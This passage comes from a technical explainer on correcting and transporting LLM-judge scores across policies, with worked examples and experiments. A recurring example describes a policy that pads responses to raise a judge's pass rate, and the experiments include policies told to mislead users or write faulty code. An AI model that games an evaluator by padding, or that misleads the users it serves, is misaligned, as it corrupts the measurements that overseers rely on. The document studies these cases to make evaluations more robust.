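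Lee and colleagues build a 95% interval from this formula, with small adjustments such as adding one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate the sensitivity and the specificity. In the example, with 1,000 target responses and 100 labels of each kind, the unadjusted interval is 0.2 ± 0.10. About 80% of the variance inside the square brackets comes from the specificity estimate, because most target responses are bad.

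The evaluator can therefore narrow the interval by labelling more bad responses and fewer good ones. Lee and colleagues choose the split using a small pilot sample of about ten labelled responses of each kind. In this example, their rule gives about 147 bad and 53 good responses, which narrows the interval to ± 0.09. The labelled set can be unbalanced because sensitivity is estimated only from good responses and specificity only from bad ones.

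They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes as the outcome. For each of six models, they used a random tenth of the labelled comparisons to estimate the judge's errors and the rest to check the corrected win rate. Over 100 random splits, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to distinguish between models of similar quality.

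### The cost in precision

Landesberg and Narayan compared the correction with their own calibration method on 9,999 human preferences between pairs of responses, where the outcome is whether the first response won. They varied the share of wins in the labelled set from 0.30 to 0.70 and kept the test set at its natural share of about 0.51. The calibration's bias ranged from −0.14 to +0.14, while the correction's average absolute bias stayed below 0.007. At those extremes, the calibration's bias was roughly 70% of the difference between the two sets' shares of wins.

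This is a clear advantage for the correction, but the design favoured it, because changing the mix of wins and losses in the labelled set leaves P(S | Y) the same by construction. The experiment shows what happens when an evaluator collects labels in unrepresentative proportions. It gives little evidence about what happens when a new policy wins less often, since such a policy may also produce losing responses of a different kind.

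When the labelled and test sets had the same share of wins, the calibration was more accurate than the correction, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032. In a separate comparison on the same preferences, both methods' 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but the calibration's were nine times narrower. This is partly because Landesberg and Narayan had to turn the judge's continuous score into a pass or a fail to apply the correction, which discards information.

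The other reason is the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad responses equally often. Dividing by J magnifies every sampling error. If J is 0.7, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate changes the estimate by 1.4 points. The judge in Landesberg and Narayan's comparison had an average J of 0.41 on the preferences, so the same error would change the estimate by 2.4 points. On a test of whether code is correct, J was 0.05, and the change would be 20 points.

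Chen and colleagues prove a related result for large samples when the base rate has not changed. They show that prediction-powered inference, whose basic version is the third estimator in the table, always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. The judge in the earlier example has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8. If the base rate is 0.5 in both environments, and there are 200 random labels and 1,000 unlabelled responses, the standard error is about 0.042 for the correction, 0.027 for the calibration and 0.035 for the labels alone.

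The correction does worse than the labels alone because it ignores the share of labeled responses that are good. Ignoring that share loses precision if the base rate is unchanged, but it protects against a changed base rate, which would make the share misleading.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better than using the same number of human labels on the target itself. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited judge scores and a base rate of 0.5, where the correction has its largest advantage. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The case for it is stronger when the evaluator can reuse old labels, because the correction then requires no new ones.

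### When the judge's errors change

A new policy can break both assumptions at once. The padding judge, which passes any good or padded response, has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.9 in the source. For the policy that pads more, the pass rate is 0.8, so the correction gives (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.9 = 0.78. The true rate is still 0.5, as in the source, so the correction is even further off than the calibration f, which gave 0.73.

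The error arises because padding lowers the judge's specificity from 0.9 to 0.4. In general, if the evaluator uses the source's sensitivity and specificity, the error in the corrected estimate is

[b × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − b) × (change in specificity)] / J

where J is the source's value. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.28.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large changes of this kind between ordinary models. He had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. These are the values of J:

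| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.181 | 0.528 |

The differences between the two models were within sampling error in mathematics but exceeded it in biology, where Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Neither model's answers were designed to deceive the judge, so these results are better evidence about everyday comparisons than results from a deliberately padded policy. But they cover only two models, and Fiedler reports more mixed results in other subjects.

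Fiedler also describes a case where applying the same correction to both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. The correction subtracts the same number from each pass rate and divides by the same J, so it can't change which model is ahead. The judge's raw verdicts must therefore have already favoured the worse model, and the correction widened the gap. Even when its assumption holds, a shared correction doesn't help rank policies, because the raw pass rates already give the right order.

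An evaluator can estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, but this requires labels for each one, so reuse saves much less labeling. Fiedler points out that even checking whether the models can share a correction requires these labels. In his simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction had a larger bias than the uncorrected verdicts.

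If a measured feature explains the change in the judge's errors, the evaluator can group responses by that feature and correct each group separately. For example, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's pass rate, and then averaging the corrected rates, weighted by each group's share of the target data.

When responses are grouped by padding, the corrected share is exact for the unpadded ones. The padded ones all pass, so J is 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. The calibration f, with padding as a covariate, gives a number for this group, but it only repeats the source's share of good responses, so the correction's undefined result is more informative.

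### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores

The correction extends to more than two scores or outcomes. Under label shift, the distribution of scores in the target is a mixture of the source's score distributions for each outcome:

P*(s) = Σ_y P(s | y) P*(y)

Each score gives one such equation. The evaluator estimates P(s | y) from the labelled source cases and P*(s) from the target's scores, then solves for the unknown shares P*(y). With two scores and two outcomes, this is the Rogan-Gladen formula. Lipton and colleagues use the same method with a classifier's predictions in place of scores to estimate how common each category has become without labels from the target.

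Besides label shift, two conditions must hold. Every outcome that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, since otherwise its score distribution is unknown. The matrix of values P(s | y) must also be invertible, so that no outcome's score distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. With two outcomes, this means J isn't 0. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or unbiased.

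Suppose experts rate responses as poor, fair or good, and the judge scores fair and good responses in the same way. We can then estimate the combined share of fair and good responses from the unlabelled scores, but not the share of each. A matrix that is close to non-invertible is also a problem. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error grows with the inverse square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which measures how close the matrix is to non-invertible. Their matrix contains joint shares P(s, y), so an outcome that is rare in the source weakens the bound even if the classifier is perfect.

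Lee and colleagues simulated a six-point scale like those that conference reviewers use, with a judge that avoided extreme scores. Of 1,000 papers, 250 belonged in the "weak accept" category. The judge put 312 there on average, and the correction using 200 labelled papers reduced this to 265. But the corrected count varied about five times as much between repetitions as the judge's count. The six-by-six matrix has many more entries to estimate than the two-by-two one, so Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories.

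Once the evaluator has an estimate of the target's base rate, she can also correct f. She uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds at each score by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. In the first example the overall odds fall from 1 to 0.25, so the odds for a pass fall from 4.5 to 1.125. The corrected values are f(pass) = 0.529 and f(fail) = 0.030, and averaging them over the target's scores gives 0.2, the target's base rate.

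### Choosing between the assumptions

The scores alone cannot show which assumption is right. In the first example, a pass rate of 0.34 implies a base rate of 0.2 if P(S | Y) is stable and 0.35 if P(Y | S) is. More unlabelled responses would make both estimates more precise without bringing them closer together.

How the cases were selected can show whether to apply the correction or use f as it is. If a team collected equal numbers of good and bad responses for the labelled set, it selected on the outcome. That leaves P(S | Y) unchanged, so the correction is appropriate as long as nothing else differs. If the team instead chose responses for labelling by their scores, perhaps to get more high-scoring examples, P(Y | S) is unchanged and f is appropriate without the correction.

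Selection by score can also happen in the target, as in best-of-n sampling. For the best of eight responses under the padding judge, f correctly gave the share of good responses as 0.907, but the correction gives 0.998.

Under Lipton and colleagues' rule, label shift is plausible for a new policy when the outcome causes the observations, as a disease causes symptoms. For a judge, the nearest equivalent question is whether the judge or the raters make more of the errors. When the outcome is an automatic test of computer code, it contains few errors, which favours the correction, although J may be too small to make it useful. Expert opinions on an essay are much noisier, and Lee and colleagues' analysis assumes that human raters agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements.

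When both the judge and the experts make errors, neither assumption holds. Suppose the judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 for a response's true quality, and the experts independently mislabel 10% of good responses and 10% of bad ones. If the share of truly good responses falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the experts would call 26% of the target responses good. The correction gives 12.5% when sensitivity and specificity are estimated from the experts' labels, and f gives 38%.

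Here the true value lies between the two estimates, because the correction overshoots the change and f undershoots it. This holds generally if only the share of truly good responses changes and the judge's errors are independent of the experts' errors. An evaluator who believes those conditions hold can report both numbers as a range. In the padding example, however, the policy changed the judge's errors, so the estimates are 0.73 and 0.78 while the true value is 0.5. The closeness of those estimates is not evidence that they are accurate, since the gap between them depends only on the judge's accuracy in the source and on how far the pass rate has moved.

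Labels for two or more earlier policies with different base rates provide some evidence, because the evaluator can check whether the judge's sensitivity and specificity vary across those policies, and whether the values of f do. By Bayes' rule, unless the judge is perfect, either sensitivity and specificity or the values of f must vary, and both may. If sensitivity and specificity hardly vary while f does, the correction is the better choice for another policy of the same kind. In Fiedler's biology results, sensitivity and specificity varied greatly between two ordinary models. An evaluator who found that would need labels from the new policy before relying on the correction.

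## Checks that need no outcome labels from the new environment

An evaluator who has outcome labels from several earlier environments can test a calibration before she collects any from the target. Suppose she has labelled responses from three policies. If the score S and some covariates Z form an admissible set, so that they block every path from the selection nodes to the outcome, then

Y ⊥ E | (S, Z)

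Here E has one value for each policy. Once the evaluator knows a response's score and covariates, knowing which policy wrote it should not help her predict the outcome.

### Comparing the labelled environments

The simplest test fits two regressions to the pooled labels. The first predicts the outcome from the score and covariates alone, and the second adds terms for the environment:

Y = h(S, Z) + error

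Y = h(S, Z) + a_E + b_E S + error

The term a_E raises or lowers the outcome by the same amount at every score in environment E. The interaction term b_E changes how steeply the outcome rises with the score. Both terms are set to zero in one baseline environment. If the set is admissible and h has the right shape, they are zero in the other environments too. An F-test compares the squared errors of the regressions with and without these terms to check whether adding them reduces the error by more than chance would explain.

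With many labels, this test can detect a difference too small to matter, so the evaluator also needs to know how wrong her estimates would be. She can find out by leaving out one environment at a time, as with surrogates:

1. Choose the covariates Z.
2. Fit the regression with and without the environment terms, and test the difference.
3. Leave out one environment, fit f to the rest, and average the residuals Y − f(S, Z) in the one left out. Repeat this for every environment.
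4. Reject Z if the environment terms are significant and any average residual is larger than the error she can accept.
5. If Z survives, fit f to all the environments together.

Take the padding judge, which passes any response that is good or padded. Three policies each produce good responses half the time, but they pad 10%, 30% and 60% of their responses. With equal numbers of labels from each policy and no covariates, the third step gives these results:

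| Policy left out | Its pass rate | f(pass) from the other two | Predicted mean (truth 0.5) | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pads 10% | 0.55 | 0.690 | 0.379 | +0.121 |
| Pads 30% | 0.65 | 0.741 | 0.481 | +0.019 |
| Pads 60% | 0.80 | 0.833 | 0.667 | −0.167 |

The score alone is not admissible. The evaluator would have missed this if she had left out only the middle policy, because the errors from the other two nearly cancel there. Leaving out the most extreme policies is more informative because the next policy may be more extreme than any of them.

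Among responses that pass, all of the unpadded ones and half of the padded ones are good, whichever policy wrote them. Including padding as a covariate therefore makes the environment terms and all three average residuals zero.

### Why passing is weak evidence

A covariate set can pass the test because there are too few labels. Suppose outcomes are 0.05 lower in one environment than in another at every score, and individual outcomes vary around f with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 100 labels from each environment, the standard error of the difference is 0.4 × √(2/100), or 0.057, and a test at the 5% level detects the difference only about 14% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,000 labels per environment. A confidence interval is more useful than a report of "no significant difference" because its width, here ±0.11, shows how large a difference the test could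 have missed.

Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no test of conditional independence works for all continuous distributions. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% whenever conditional independence holds, its chance of detecting any particular dependence is also at most 5%.

The difficulty comes from conditioning on a continuous variable. If scores have many decimal places, no two responses have exactly the same score, so the evaluator can't compare policies at the same score. A sufficiently jagged function f, identical in every environment, could then pass through all the data points and produce what looks like a difference between policies. To rule this out, she has to make an assumption about f, such as that it is smooth. If the assumption is wrong, the test can give a wrong result. For example, fitting a straight line to a curved relation can produce significant environment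 terms merely because the policies have different ranges of scores.

A score from 1 to 5 avoids the problem, since many responses share each value, but adding response length as a covariate brings it back. Grouping the lengths helps only if length differences within each group don't matter.

Even unlimited labels can test the calibration only against differences that exist among the source environments. In the example, all three policies are equally good, so their labels provide no evidence about what happens when quality falls. The function that passed every test predicts a mean of 0.42 for a policy that pads 60% of its responses and produces only 30% good ones. To learn about such a policy, the evaluator needs labels from a weaker model. She should therefore choose source policies that differ in the ways she expects future policies to differ.

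When searching for covariates, ten candidates form 1,024 possible sets, and with few labels some inadmissible sets will pass by luck. An environment not used in the search provides a fairer test of the chosen set.

### Searching for an admissible set without a graph

Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, compute the probability that a covariate set is suitable instead of testing whether it is. They note that p-values from different sets are not directly comparable, which makes them awkward to use in a search.

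Their method is for medical researchers who have a randomised experiment from one population and patient records from another, the target. Both datasets must contain the treatment, the outcome and the same pre-treatment covariates, so the method needs outcomes from the target but no experiment there.

It looks for a set Z that is admissible and also removes the confounding between treatment and outcome in the target's records. If Z does both, then, with X as the treatment again,

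P(Y | do(X), Z, source) = P(Y | X, Z, target)

The experiment gives the left side and the records give the right side. Lelova and colleagues compare two hypotheses. The first is that the two sides are equal, so the target's records should predict the results of the experiment. The second is that the records do not help predict them. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to convert the probability of the results under each hypothesis into the probability that Z is suitable.

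Suppose that 80 of 100 treated patients in the target's records recovered, and 8 of 10 treated patients recovered in the experiment. If every recovery rate is equally likely before any data, the hypothesis that the two underlying recovery rates are equal makes the experiment's results about 3.2 times as probable as the hypothesis that they differ. The probability that the rates are equal is then 76%. If only 3 of the 10 had recovered, it would be 2%. With several groups of patients, the method multiplies the groups' ratios together.

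The search starts with no covariates and adds or removes one at a time, as long as each change makes the experiment's results more probable under the first hypothesis. It considers only variables in the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. Lelova and colleagues prove that if any suitable set exists, this boundary contains one. If the probability for the best set exceeds 50%, the method combines both datasets to estimate the effect. Otherwise it returns no estimate.

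For discrete data, they also prove that as both datasets grow, the probability approaches 1 for suitable sets and 0 for all others. The proof assumes that confounding in the target never exactly cancels the difference between the populations. If it did, the two sides would agree even though neither gave the target's true effect.

In simulations with 5,000 target records and 50 to 300 experimental cases, the method identified the one suitable set, and did so more reliably as the experiment grew. A harder test used data from an email marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers. Lelova and colleagues altered the outcomes for some customers so that no set was suitable, then counted how often the method rejected the full set of covariates in 20 runs:

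| Customers in the altered subgroup | Experimental cases | Rejections by the new method | Rejections by an earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 15% | 50 | 5 | 9 |
| 15% | 300 | 8 | 20 |
| 15% | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |

The earlier test, by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, checks for bias in small subgroups, and the table shows its results at the strictest setting. In the simulations it did worse than the new method because it often rated unsuitable sets as suitable. But in the email data, when the problem affected 15% of customers, the new method missed it in half of the runs with 1,000 cases. An evaluator might face a similar problem if a new policy fails only on a minority of prompts, such as those in one language.

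A calibration function involves no treatment effect, so the condition about confounding does not apply. The remaining condition is that one relation between score and outcome fits two environments. An evaluator could apply the same comparison to her labelled sources, treating one of them as the target, and rank covariate sets by the result. The comparison requires outcome labels, so she could not apply it to an unlabelled target.

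### Comparing the target's scores with the labelled ones

If the target has scores but no labels, the evaluator can still check whether the calibration f was fitted on similar scores. One of the two measures Landesberg and Narayan use is the share of target scores below the lowest labelled score or above the highest. They suggest a limit of 5% for this share.

The limit matters because the labels don't determine the isotonic fit outside the labelled range. Above the highest labelled score, any extension of f that never decreases fits the labels equally well, and software usually repeats the last fitted value. If the highest labelled score is 0.8 and f(0.8) is 0.7, a response that scores 0.95 also gets 0.7, even if such responses are nearly always good. If 20% of the target's scores exceed 0.8 and the true average for those responses is between 0.7 and 1, the estimated mean could be too low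 by as much as 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

The 5% figure comes from a worst case. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, f can be wrong by at most 1 for any response, so if 5% of responses have scores outside the range, they can shift the mean by at most 0.05. This bound doesn't cover errors on the other 95% of responses. Landesberg and Narayan chose their default limits for evaluations meant to detect differences of about 0.02, so even 0.05 is a loose limit.

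When the share exceeds 5% and f is nearly flat at the ends of its range, they advise reporting only rankings, with bounds, and not levels, until someone labels responses in the uncovered range. The flatness condition is hard to justify for an isotonic fit. If f is still rising steeply at its highest labelled score, outcomes probably keep rising beyond it, so repeating the last value is more likely to be wrong than if f were flat.

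The measure also depends on only two labelled responses, those with the lowest and highest scores. If the score is continuous, on average about 6% of new scores will fall outside the range with 30 labels, and about 4% with 50, even if nothing has changed. A single labelled response with an unusual score can also stretch the range across a region where f has almost no data.

Scores within the range can therefore still have few labels near them. In the programming test by Landesberg and Narayan, one policy wrote faulty code by design, and 31% of its scores fell below the tenth percentile of the source's scores. The calibration overestimated that policy's pass rate by 0.28, which they attribute to there being few labels among low scores. An evaluator can check for this by counting the labels near the scores that are common in the target.

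The second measure compares the whole distributions. The evaluator divides the scores into bins and finds the share of source scores, p_b, and of target scores, q_b, in each bin b. The Bhattacharyya overlap is

overlap = Σ_b √(p_b q_b)

The Bhattacharyya coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no bin in common. Landesberg and Narayan suggest reweighting old responses to estimate a new policy's mean only if the coefficient is at least 0.85, because reweighting works badly when the old policy rarely produced the kinds of responses that the new one does. They convert 0.85 into a Hellinger distance of 0.39, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, but not into an error in the estimated mean. They offer the limit as a working rule for reweighting, not as a test of f.

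### Why no unlabelled check can establish transport

Suppose the source gives f(pass) = 0.9 and f(fail) = 0.2, and 60% of the target's responses pass. The estimated mean outcome is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Now consider two possible targets with exactly the same prompts, responses and scores:

| | Good among passes | Good among fails | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1: raters as in the source | 90% | 20% | 0.62 |
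| Target 2: stricter raters | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |

The calibration is right for target 1 and too high by 0.22 for target 2. Any check without target labels is a rule that takes the source data and the target's X, A and S, and returns "pass" or "fail". These inputs have the same distribution in both targets, so

P(pass | target 1) = P(pass | target 2)

If a check that uses no outcome labels correctly passes target 1 with 95% probability, it also passes target 2 with 95% probability, however complicated the check is and however many unlabelled responses it uses.

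Knowing that the raters haven't changed rules out target 2, but the problem remains if the new policy writes responses unlike any in the source. Suppose it answers with diagrams, which no earlier policy did. Raters who like diagrams and raters who dislike them would have given the same labels to all the source responses, so we can again construct two targets with the same unlabelled data and different true means.

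The evaluator can in principle predict the raters' verdicts on target responses from the labelled source data if the raters are the same and every kind of target response also appears in that data. But to decide which responses count as the same kind, she needs covariates that capture everything relevant to the raters, and she was trying to check whether she has such covariates.

A change in the scores is not evidence against transport either. If P(Y | S) is stable, f remains correct for any distribution of scores within the labelled range. The padding judge gives an example of each kind of mistake. In the source, 55% of responses pass, and every prompt has the same mix of responses:

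| Target | Pass rate | Overlap with source | Error in the estimate from f(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that pads 60% of responses | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.227 too high |
| Best of eight source responses | 0.998 | 0.77 | None |

With a minimum of 0.85, the evaluator would accept the calibration for the first target, where it is badly wrong, and reject it for the second, where it is exact. The source contains both scores, pass and fail, so the range check flags neither target.

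Low overlap is still a reason to look more closely, because f may have been estimated from few labels at the scores that are now common. More source labels at those scores would make f more precise there, but would not show whether f matches the target raters' labels.

Unlabelled scores can sometimes refute the rival assumption that P(S | Y) is stable. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, it passes 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, so the pass rate for any mixture should be between 20% and 90%. A pass rate of 95% in a large sample therefore shows that the judge's error rates have changed and that the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old rates is wrong. A pass rate within the range is consistent with stable error rates but does not confirm them.

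### Testing the judge by altering its input

Another way to look for trouble is to alter the material that the judge reads and see how its answers change. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose that a judge's performance should decline as its input gets noisier, and that users should distrust a judge whose performance does not. ("Calibration" here means deciding whether to trust a judge for a task, and produces no function f.)

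Researchers used GPT-5-mini to predict the known labels of existing datasets while adding noise to the inputs. They dropped words and introduced typing errors in texts, and randomly changed the numbers in tables. They repeated the task five times at each noise level, fitted a straight line to performance against noise, and tested whether it sloped downwards. Performance fell significantly on all four text datasets, which involved judging sentiment, but on only 49 of 138 tabular classification datasets and 5 of 21 datasets that required predicting a number.

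The protocol is meant for settings with few trusted labels, but it still needs some, because Khomiakov and Frellsen measure performance against the correct answers. An evaluator can run it on labelled source cases but not on a target without labels.

Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that a judge unaffected by noise may be relying on memorised data or weak cues. It may also have been close to guessing even without noise, with little accuracy to lose. They measured accuracy without noise on 124 of the classification datasets, and the median was 0.62 where noise had made no significant difference and 0.69 where it had. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.04 to 0.19, so the data do not settle whether insensitivity to noise is associated with lower accuracy.

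The protocol could expose a judge that ignores its input before anyone pays for a large evaluation. But a judge can pass the protocol and still have a calibration that fails for the next policy. If typing errors stop the padding judge from recognising good responses, its accuracy falls as noise increases, as the protocol expects, so it passes. It still gives padded responses higher scores, so f fails for a policy that pads more.

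An evaluator can learn more about transport from edits whose effect on the outcome she already knows. She might add empty filler to 200 responses and have the judge score both versions. If she is confident that raters would ignore the filler, she can attribute any systematic rise in scores to judge error without collecting labels. She then knows to record filler as a covariate. The method works only for features that she thinks of and can edit into a response.

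## Testing the calibration on a small labelled sample

An evaluator needs only an audit sample to test whether the calibration is right on average for the target. An audit sample is a small random sample of target responses with outcome labels. She doesn't need to know which mechanisms have changed.

### What the mean residual measures

Each outcome equals its calibrated value plus its residual:

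Y = f(S, X) + [Y − f(S, X)]

Averaging both sides over the target and moving one term gives

E_target[Y] − E_target[f(S, X)] = E_target[Y − f(S, X)]

The left side is the true mean minus the calibrated mean. The right side is the mean residual, which the evaluator can estimate from the audit sample. A mean residual of −0.1 means that f overestimates the policy's mean by 0.1. The equation holds for any causal graph and any f, even one that gives every response the same value, and it doesn't require the score to be sufficient.

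Mean transport requires only this average to be zero, so errors at some scores can offset errors at others. Admissibility requires the full outcome distributions to match between source and target, which means ten distributions with five scores and two types of prompt. If f is accurate in the source, admissibility implies mean transport, but not the reverse. Mean transport is much easier to test, but a pass applies only to the mean outcome of one policy on one mix of prompts.

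The mean residual can differ from zero for two reasons. Let μ_source(S, X) be the true average outcome in the source at a given score and covariates, and μ_target(S, X) the same average in the target. Then

E_target[Y − f] = E_target[μ_target − μ_source] + E_target[μ_source − f]

The first term on the right is a real change in the relation between scores and outcomes. The second is error from estimating f with a limited number of source labels. More source labels usually shrink the second term without changing the first. But if f has the wrong shape, as an isotonic fit does when outcomes fall at the highest scores, the second term can remain no matter how many labels the evaluator has.

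### Running the test

1. Draw m responses at random from the target and have the target's raters label them.
2. Subtract f(S, X) from each label to get the residuals. None of these labels may have gone into fitting f.
3. Compute the mean residual r and the standard deviation s of the residuals.
4. Estimate V, the variance in r that comes from uncertainty about f.
5. Compute t = r / √(s²/m + V) and its p-value.
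6. Reject mean transport if the p-value is below 0.05, or below 0.05/k when testing k policies.

The sample has to be random because which responses get labelled may otherwise depend on their quality. Suppose that 80% of the responses with a certain score are good, as f predicts, and that users rate 20% of the bad ones but only 5% of the good ones. Half of the rated responses are then bad, so the mean residual at that score is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, even though f is exactly right. The documentation of *CJE*, the software package for Landesberg and Narayan's method, warns that voluntary ratings and hand-picked cases can reverse a comparison between policies. The evaluator can use unequal sampling rates if she sets them herself, because she can then weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection.

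The audit labels must be new because isotonic regression makes the residuals average zero on the sample used for fitting, whether or not the calibration is correct. If the audit sample includes several responses to one prompt, the evaluator should treat them as a single observation, since their errors tend to be similar.

For step 4, Landesberg and Narayan divide the source labels into K groups. They leave out one group at a time, refit f and recompute the mean residual, which gives K values r₁, …, r_K. Then

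V = (K − 1)/K × Σ_k (r_k − average of the r_k)²

Suppose the residuals on 50 audit labels have a mean of −0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Without V, the standard error is 0.028 and the p-value is 0.04. If uncertainty about f adds a standard error of 0.02, the total standard error is 0.035 and the p-value rises to 0.09.

The right p-value depends on the question. The test without V checks whether this particular function is right on average in the target, whatever the reason for any error, while the test with V checks whether the relation between scores and outcomes has changed. Suppose the evaluator learned f from 50 labels and audits it with 50 more, and neither the distribution of scores nor their relation to outcomes has changed. The test without V still rejects about 17% of the time, because it picks up the estimation error in f. Including V is more consistent when her reported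 confidence interval for the policy already allows for uncertainty in f.

The stricter limit in step 6 is the Bonferroni correction. If an evaluator runs independent tests on four policies at the 5% level and the calibration holds for all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Testing each policy at 0.05/4, or 0.0125, keeps the overall chance at or below 5%.

### How many labels the test needs

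For a single policy and a well-estimated f, the standard error of the mean residual is s/√m, and the test rejects when the mean residual is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To be 80% sure of exceeding that limit, the true bias must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest bias that the test detects with 80% probability is therefore

detectable bias = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√m = 2.8 × s/√m

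With a standard deviation of 0.2, on an outcome scale from 0 to 1, this gives:

| Audit labels per policy | Standard error | Detectable bias, one policy | Detectable bias, four policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 780 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,240 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the bias to be detected, so detecting half the bias takes four times as many labels. Testing four policies raises each figure by about a fifth.

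Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 audit labels per policy, which is enough to catch a large failure. But a calibration bias of 0.02 could create or hide a difference between policies of the size they want to detect, and the test would find such a bias only 11% of the time with 50 labels and 29% with 200.

Uncertainty in f limits the test further. If f is fitted to 250 source labels with the same residual standard deviation, its average error has a standard error of about 0.013. Even with an unlimited audit sample, the evaluator would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a change in the relation smaller than about 0.035. She could measure f's average error in the target precisely, but she could not tell whether it came from a change in the relation or from the original fit.

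### The Chatbot Arena experiment

In their Chatbot Arena experiment, Landesberg and Narayan applied this test to four policies, using the calibration from a fifth. This source policy was a Llama 3.3 model with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the outcomes. Both had the same instructions, to give a rating from 0 to 100 based on relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness.

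| Target policy | What differs from the source | Result at the 0.0125 level |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Only the random seed | Pass |
| New system prompt | The model imagines parallel universes and picks the response that helps the user most | Pass |
| Larger model | Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters | Pass |
| Unhelpful | The system prompt tells the model to confuse and mislead | Fail, mean residual −0.31 (p < 0.001) |

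They ran the tests with labels for 25% of responses, or about 1,240 labels per policy on the full set of 4,961 prompts. That is at least six times the number they recommend. With that many labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, the tests would probably have detected a bias of 0.02, so the three passes are good evidence that any errors were small. An evaluator who follows the advice and gets three passes from 50 labels each has much weaker evidence.

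The three policies that passed were also similar to the source. Two used the same model as the source, and the third used a larger model from the same family. Landesberg and Narayan report means of roughly 0.75 for the ordinary policies. With means this similar, a function that ignored the score and gave every response the source's average would also have little error.

The policy that failed was easy to catch. Its bias of 0.31 is about 11 standard errors with 50 labels, and *CJE* includes a sample of the same data in which 50 held-out labels per policy are enough for the unhelpful policy to fail. This is only weak evidence that the test would catch smaller errors.

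Landesberg and Narayan say the failure leaves the ranking intact because the unhelpful policy's corrected mean, about 0.48, is still well below the others' 0.75. But if the corrected mean were 0.48, the uncorrected estimate would be 0.31 higher, at 0.79, and would rank the unhelpful policy above the others. The claim makes sense if 0.48 is the estimate before correction, which would put the true mean at about 0.17. That reading also fits the experiment's overall results, in which the calibrated estimates ranked more than 90% of policy pairs correctly.

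A more serious limitation is that the outcomes came from GPT-5, not people. If both models overrate confident but mistaken answers, the error appears in both the scores and the outcomes, and the mean residual stays at zero. The current *CJE* documentation therefore describes the experiment as "a model-reference study, not human validation".

The developers have also tested calibration with human outcomes on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians graded against written criteria. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were overconfident by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points over 29,511 records. After calibration with 5% of the physicians' labels, the estimates came within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the result from all the labels. In an earlier release of the software, Landesberg and Narayan wrote that both judges "converged to the physician ground truth". The later documentation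 is more cautious and describes a single retrospective run, with no repeated splits of the data. The labels and the estimates came from the same collection of records, so the test does not show whether the calibration carries over to another environment.

Chen and colleagues also found that confidence intervals from uncorrected judge scores can miss the true value every time. This supports calibrating the scores but doesn't show that a calibration can be reused. Fiedler's results bear more directly on reuse and are less reassuring than the three passes. His judges' accuracy on biology questions differed widely between two ordinary models from different developers, a kind of change that the Arena experiment didn't include.

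### A model that judged its own code

Landesberg and Narayan's experiment on the MBPP programming tasks used the results of automatic tests as real outcomes. Five policies wrote solutions to 257 problems, attempting most of them more than once. GPT-4o-mini was one of the five policies and also the judge, which estimated the probability that a solution would pass.

| Policy | Pass rate | Difference from source | Mean residual |
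|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard instructions (source) | 87.4% | | |
| GPT-4o, expert instructions | 87.2% | −0.002 | Not significant |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 87.4% | 0 | Not significant |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | −0.065 (p = 0.006) |
| Deliberately faulty code | 56.0% | −0.314 | −0.280 (p < 0.001) |

The calibration failure for GPT-4o-mini is more informative than the one in the Arena experiment because nobody designed this policy to fail and the outcomes did not depend on another model's evaluation.

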